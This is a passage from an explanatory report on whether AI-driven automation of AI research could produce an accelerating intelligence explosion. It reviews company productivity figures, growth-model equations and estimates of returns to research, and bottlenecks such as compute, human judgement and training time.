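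In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on a question from AI safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

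The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond writing code on request. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the winning approach did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. Trial and error also works best when there is a clear score to raise, as there was in this experiment.

Anthropic also tried to test research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the model's idea only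 about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic selected both sets by how well the researcher had done, so neither shows whether models or researchers have better judgment overall. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models' judgment is improving, because the moments stayed the same while the models changed.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published a similar account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that its staff were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that their agents were succeeding more often at complex tasks.

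OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 of computing a day. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson estimated how fast total use was growing.

These figures measure what goes into research, so they are weaker evidence of progress than METR's index. A researcher who runs twice as many agents might get twice as much done, or might just be repeating the same attempts. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because AI research has many other possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

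### Passing a test and feeling faster

Some of these measurements probably overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether software maintainers would accept fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent agents. So an agent can pass the test and still leave work for a person.

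Surveys have a different weakness because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is now out of date. By February 2026 METR had newer data pointing towards a speedup, but its size was hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant to any survey that asks staff to rate their own speed.

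Anthropic has run several such surveys. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, the average estimate had risen to about 12 times in informal polls where staff voted with emoji on Slack. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

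Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. In its May 2026 review, METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Bad surveys can therefore understate AI's abilities as well as overstate them. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence.

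### From more code to faster progress

The four quantities can now be set side by side for one company.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | Why it may overstate AI's effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 times as much per engineer | Much of the extra code may be for less important work |
| Tasks done | 52-fold speedup on one fixed task | Most research lacks such a clear score |
| Researcher productivity | 4 times in March, 12 times in October | Staff estimated it themselves, and research also needs computing power |
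| Pace of progress | 1.9 times, or 1.4 with all developers' models | Hiring and other causes contributed |

The figures are less contradictory than they look, because a large gain in one quantity usually produces a smaller gain in the next. For example, suppose a researcher's output depends one-third on code and two-thirds on everything else:

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note for METR, argued from standard economic assumptions that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies that individual researchers get more than twice as much done.

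Cotra works backward from the pace of progress to the productivity of researchers. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which is three times as much as before.

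Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding methods three times as fast requires nine times as much work. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, then raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. She means that each researcher would do ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams don't produce in proportion to their size.

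Cotra notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the polls were informal and her answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI has multiplied the pace by 1.6 instead of 2, the same calculation has better methods advancing 2.2 times as fast, which takes about 5 times as much work instead of 9. At 1.4, it takes only about 3 times as much, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

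### Why a doubling does not yet show a self-sustaining loop

Suppose a new AI tool doubles the pace of progress from 15 points a year to 30, and the pace then stays at 30. A single improvement in how people work could produce this large speedup, as when a laboratory replaces hand calculation with computers. If AI progress were feeding on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating, the pace would keep rising, for example to 60 and then 120. METR's main estimate compares one steady rate before October 2025 with another steady rate after it. A year of noisy scores is not enough to show whether the second rate is itself increasing, although that rate would be increasing if dprkay's guess of a recent rise from 1.5 to 2 is right.

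A sustained doubling of the pace of research is more significant than it first appears, as Cotra argues, because researchers need more and more help from AI to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. If the pace stays doubled for several years without extra growth in staff or compute, AI's contribution must have been growing throughout.

But that contribution can grow because companies spend more on it. OpenAI's use of agents has been doubling about every month, largely because its researchers are running more of them, and dprkay estimates that it can double only a few more times before the cost becomes unsustainable. Growth that depends on rising budgets would slow when budgets rose more slowly. For a loop to sustain itself, each round of AI-made improvements must help the next enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, without spending having to grow ever faster.

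People also remain essential. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them might be.

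## Under what conditions would the loop accelerate?

Recent models of whether the loop could sustain itself adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. It sets growing research effort against ideas that get harder to find. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same system.
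- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- L is research labour, and δ sets how much each researcher contributes.
- λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves by the time A has quadrupled.

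With a fixed number of human researchers, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Jones explained steady growth in the past by arguing that better technology supported a larger population, with more people to find ideas.

AI could provide the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI systems can do all of the research, and let C be the computing power that runs them. The number of automated researchers is then proportional to C × A, because more efficient software runs more of them on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI might be able to run about 20 million of them, though the true number could be ten times larger or smaller. The estimate is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents have used on research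 tasks lasting up to eight hours. It assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's.

Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^p

Here p = 1 + λ − β, and k = δ × C^λ, which stays constant while computing power does. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate increases if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates with no extra chips or people, and decreases if λ is smaller.

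Economists usually express the condition through the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, and so when p is above 1. Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p. The returns parameter and p have the same threshold but different values. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns parameter is 2 and p is 1.3.

### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.7 a year and λ is 0.6. When p is not 1, the solution of the equation is:

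A = (1 − (p − 1) × k × t)^(−1/(p − 1))

If β is 0.8, then p is 0.8, and after five years A is 1.7⁵, or about 14. The table compares this result with those for three other values of β.

| β | r | First doubling of A | Each later doubling | A after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.06 years | Takes 15% longer than the last | 14 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.99 years | Takes the same time | 33 |
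| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.96 years | Takes 7% less time | 74 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.89 years | Takes 19% less time | Infinite after 4.8 years |

Progress can be fast without accelerating. In the first row, r is below 1 and growth is slowing, but software becomes 14 times as efficient in five years.

The rows are also similar at the start. After one year, A is 1.9 in the first row and 2.2 in the last, so it would be hard to distinguish these futures with only a year of noisy measurements.

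### What the infinity means

In the last row, A is about 450 after 4 years, 16,000 after 4.5 years and 1.9 million after 4.7 years. Each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 4.8 years, at which point A has what mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, just as exponential growth stops describing an animal population that is running out of food. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers and physics limit how efficient software can become. The equation could still be useful if it first described progress well over a large range. An explosion that levelled off after making software 100,000 times as efficient would follow the curve for most of 4.8 years.

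Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 10 tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. If it stops making mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100 per cent.

A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of automated researchers grows but their quality stays the same. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even an unlimited number of automated researchers might be poor at work whose results are hard to score, so infinite efficiency would not guarantee that AI exceeded people at everything.

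### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from periods of fairly steady progress. The percentage growth rate of A is δ × L^λ / A^β. For this to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains r as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles once, r is 1. If it doubles twice, and so quadruples, r is 2.

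*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of r, about 1.07. In its central figures, software becomes 2.51 times as efficient each year while staff numbers at leading AI companies grow 2.36-fold, so r is log 2.51 / log 2.36. The paper compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues.

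| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
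| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, where their 90 per cent interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. The chess estimate is the lowest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that chess has the most readily available data. The paper concludes that the evidence for explosive growth is inconclusive but that developers should prepare for the possibility.

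The language-model estimates are more relevant than chess, but harder to trust. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If important ideas came from people in neighbouring fields, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth, in which case r is lower than estimated. But most estimates cover only pretraining, and including gains from later training and better harnesses could make r higher.

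Most estimates of efficiency use the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run a trained model. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen, which he puts at 3.2-fold a year. This estimate alone would make r about 1.36, but it comes from a small number of models over a short period, so he combines it with three slower estimates based on training.

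The data fit both a loop that accelerates and one that fades, though if anything they fit acceleration slightly better. They are far from good enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

### How fast could it go?

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply if AI did all of the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the present pace of software progress in training. Nine doublings would then take:

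4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The series reaches a singularity two months later, after about 19 months in total, so the equation would probably stop being a good guide around then.

This speed depends on λ as well as r. With λ at 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. Most models assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is lowered to 0.6, as in the worked example, while r and the first doubling stay the same, a tenfold speedup takes about 37 months instead of 17. So people who agree on r could still disagree by years about how long an explosion would take.

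The calculation also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow or stop the loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got conflicting results. On the other hand, millions of automated researchers might start at a much faster pace than today's.

### When AI does only part of the research

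All of this assumes full automation. While people still do some of the work, a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency adds less than 1 per cent to the research effort. Call the percentage it adds q. The exponent p is then 1 + λq − β, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to:

r × q > 1

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI development already meets a condition of this kind. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, and goes as follows:

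1. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. So r is about 1.
2. Each time efficiency triples, research effort therefore has to triple too, or progress will slow.
3. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points.
4. For 7 points to triple research effort, each point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then compare this threshold with experience. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The index for the company's public models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI was not clearly helping. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a 7-point rise makes research about 1.8 times as productive, well short of the tripling the threshold requires.

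So the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, even by a staff estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. But they expect the gain per point to rise because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The result is also sensitive to the first step. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which the present 9 per cent would already exceed. However, research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would make r smaller. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

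A METR research note (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and says that "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" cannot be ruled out.

### More researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli objects that the standard model assumes enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the assumption is false, running more copies of a system that lacks an essential skill will not supply that skill.

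His own model divides research into many tasks, all of them needed. AI can improve in two ways:

- It can do its present tasks with less computing, which is like hiring more automated researchers.
- It can learn to do tasks that previously required people.

The loop can accelerate by itself only if AI both becomes more efficient at the tasks it can do and learns to do new ones, with a returns parameter above 1 for each kind of progress. If AI becomes ever more efficient at 90 per cent of the work, the people doing the other 10 per cent limit the overall pace. If AI learns to do nearly everything but its efficiency stays the same, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

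For efficiency, this is the 1.07 in the table. To measure the other kind, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still requires people. If people were doing 40 per cent of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 16 per cent and a second to about 6 per cent.

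Better software accounts for only about half of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power accounts for the rest. Even so, the returns parameter for learning new tasks is estimated at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, which suggests that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. But this assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI. Choosing a promising research direction might take a person only an hour, and a longer time horizon would be little evidence that a model could do it well.

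Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of runs, and in another 37 per cent only the efficiency condition failed. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The most useful finding may be how much the result depends on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. A different value for this rate could also reverse the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, and AI companies could measure it much better than outsiders can.

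### Feedback through chips and money

The models so far hold computing power fixed, but companies can also spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops using a general theory that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published in 2026. In their version, each loop has a strength, and progress accelerates if the strengths add up to more than 1. For example, suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through spending on chips and data add 0.4. Progress would accelerate because the total is 1.1, although neither would be enough alone.

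Davidson and his co-authors find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The hardware loops would take longer because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres. These loops make eventual acceleration more likely, but they give little reason to expect a takeoff within months.

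### Progress comes in generations

The equation also wrongly treats every small gain as immediately available for producing the next one. A better training method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work, so the loop proceeds in separate steps that each take time.

This makes a large difference. Take the last row of the worked example, in which A became infinite after 4.8 years, but suppose that a new system arrives only once a year. Each year's gain then depends on the system available at the start of that year:

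A next year = A this year + 0.7 × (A this year)^1.3

A grows from 1 to 1.7 in the first year, then to 3.1, 6.1, 13.5 and 34 over the next four years. Growth still accelerates, and A passes 200,000 after ten years, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord proves a general result about this. Let the generation time be the time one trip round the loop takes. A singularity occurs if and only if:

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, however many rounds there are; and
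2. A eventually exceeds every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the loop completes finitely many rounds before a given date, and each round adds a finite amount to A, then A is still finite on that date. For A to become infinite by then, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds in that time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough for a singularity to occur. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, and the next eight. The total therefore grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, the total never exceeds 2 years.

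Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If successive rounds lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, A could grow by an astronomical factor in each round without producing a singularity. If the rounds shortened only slightly faster, small, diminishing additions to A would be enough, as long as their total had no upper limit.

### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose it doubles every two years, and that AI takes over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

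2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. Now suppose that each round takes at least three months, perhaps because building and testing new equipment cannot go faster. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before, but after that speed doubles only four times a year.

| Time | Speed with no AI researchers | Speed with no minimum round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
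|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 years | 8 | – | 8,192 |

With a minimum generation time, the explosion becomes steady exponential growth, but by a factor of 16 a year instead of 1.4. Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. Progress would accelerate as AI reduced the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time could fall no further, and then level off as AI approached some limit on its capabilities.

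The rate of growth therefore depends heavily on how short a generation can be. If each generation doubles capability, a minimum of three months allows 16-fold growth a year, while a minimum of one month allows about 4,000-fold. Generation times vary widely among existing loops. A model can revise its harness in seconds, though Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. A new method of making chips can take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

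Ord's result is a good reason to doubt forecasts that depend on a true singularity, but it does not rule out a dangerously fast takeoff. He points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Measurements over a few months or years can provide evidence about whether a singularity is coming, but they cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the pattern would suggest an approaching singularity under the standard equation, but it would also fit growth that accelerates forever without reaching one. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

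## What could slow the loop or stop it?

In the growth equation, more automated researchers always mean faster progress, but real research also needs chips for experiments, judgement about what to try, and time for training and testing. If AI multiplies the researchers but not these other inputs, the loop could run more slowly than the equation predicts or stop accelerating.

### Chips for experiments

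Many ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers usually find out which ones work by training models. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a week can test only 100 ideas a week, even if its automated researchers propose a million. But those researchers could also put more thought into choosing better experiments or designing smaller ones.

How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If labour and computing are equally important, a standard formula is:

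research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing, which Cotra assumed in her estimate of researcher productivity. The table shows the factor by which output rises when labour increases and computing stays fixed.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
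| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research output no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion driven by software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they find implausible.

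They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company buys more of it per employee, and the size of the increase shows how well computing can replace people. If σ is 2.58, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when its relative price halves. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much.

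The simplest version gave an estimate of 2.58. But small experiments may not show what works in the largest models, so a second version counted only how many experiments a company could run near that size. Its estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The versions disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

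The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. They include only 27 yearly observations, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still called the findings inconclusive and listed no better direct estimate.

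Companies could work around the shortage by learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. AI systems doing research could keep making progress on the same chips if they kept getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that nobody knows how well this works for new ideas at the largest scales.

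Even good ideas may need more chips before they pay off. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing and much smaller ones otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing) × training computing

If a company has 100 units of computing, raising the quality of its algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further doesn't increase capability until the company gets more chips.

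If experiments near full size are necessary, a shortage of chips would prevent a software-only explosion. Progress could still be fast, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If small experiments are enough, the shortage would only slow the loop. Companies could find out which is true by giving some randomly chosen teams more AI labour and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

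### Work that still needs people

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes 10 days, so it goes ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI can make it go any faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

speedup = 1 / (share left to people + share automated / speed of the AI)

If the AI is only ten times as fast as people at the 90 per cent of the work it does, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. The same limit applies to a whole organisation. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, compares automating 90 per cent of AI research to hiring ten times as many people.

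Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did that share instantly and helped with nothing else, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain can be larger because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. But a team might partly make up for scarce human work with plentiful AI work, for example by running many rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model allows for this. With his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, automating 90 per cent of the work with unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by up to about 370.

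The limit on the speedup also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Automating 99 per cent of the work allows a hundredfold speedup even with fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can occur even if AI never learns to do everything, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough. The need for human work would therefore prevent an explosion only if AI stopped taking over that work or took it over too slowly.

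Research judgement seems the bottleneck most likely to remain. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay on automated research, describes how a good researcher may have an insight, refine it for months, recruit colleagues and persuade managers to provide chips. It says models rarely have such insights. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers from leading AI agents' attempts at open-ended research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check.

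AI's judgement also shows signs of improving, including in Anthropic's test on moments when its researchers had made a wrong choice. Chan and colleagues report that models are sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

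A company might compensate for a model's poor judgement by testing more of its ideas. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in fifty of the model's. The model would have to test ten times as many ideas to find the same number that work, which would take ten times the computing power. Poor judgement therefore makes a shortage of chips worse, while an AI with excellent judgement would need fewer chips to make the same progress.

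The loop's speed also depends on how many improvements are left to find. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive that a company's researchers make AI about four times as efficient each year. Ten times as many researchers might increase that yearly gain tenfold, double it, or raise it by only a fifth, depending on how many good ideas people have missed.

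If AI can help with only some parts of the work, progress may come in spurts. Suppose half the cost of training comes from calculations that AI can make more efficient, and the other half from work it can't improve. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of progress to be fast for a while and then stall until AI can help with the harder part. While it is fast, it could look like the start of an explosion. If agents produced open-ended research that experts accept, that would be a sign that judgement was no longer holding AI back. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing for this as models improve.

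### Training runs and slow tests

Suppose a developer spends six months on research and then three months training the next model. If the research took no time, the cycle would shrink from nine months to the three needed for training, so new models would arrive only three times as often, though each could be a bigger advance than the last.

More efficient training can shorten the wait, but if the developer uses a fourfold gain in efficiency to repeat the same run in about three weeks, none of the gain is left for a stronger model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much developers can avoid long runs by training more efficiently or by doing further work on an existing model. Long runs would probably delay an explosion and limit its speed, but not stop progress. If the interval between major models shrinks while the gains from each stay as large, this obstacle is weakening.

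Some skills are slow to learn because feedback takes a long time to arrive. A computer can test a program in seconds, but testing a drug in people takes years. If an AI needs 100 month-long experiments and each depends on the result of the last, they will take more than eight years however fast the AI thinks.

This matters more as developers run short of human writing. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for the shortage by learning from their own attempts, which are easy to check. In biology, they may have to rely more on experiments that are slow, expensive or hard to interpret.

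The loop depends mostly on skills that are quick to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve faster and faster at coding and mathematics while progressing slowly in messier fields. They also point out that progress could spread to those fields if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples. Researchers could check for this by comparing AI's progress at coding with its progress in fields where feedback is slow, such as laboratory biology.

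### Objections in principle

Some people doubt that the loop could lead to an intelligence explosion even with enough chips and time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found more doubt about explosive growth among academics than among staff at leading AI companies. They had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may not be typical.

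In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so raising a brain's intelligence on its own makes little sense. He doubted, for example, that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and accumulated knowledge, which no individual could produce alone. He added that science already improves itself, because its discoveries provide better tools for research, yet its progress has been roughly steady despite exponentially growing resources.

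This is a good reason to doubt that a program could become vastly more capable just by thinking about its own code. It is less persuasive against AI that does research in a data centre, which has learned from a large part of what people have written and can run experiments with code, chips and other models, the environment where it needs to be good. Human brains also evolved for prehistoric life, yet people used them to get to the Moon. If Chollet is right, AI's abilities should stop growing wherever its supply of new data and experience stops. Large gains on unfamiliar tasks without such a supply would be evidence against his view.

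The philosopher David Thorstad gave a more detailed case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and offers several reasons for doubt:

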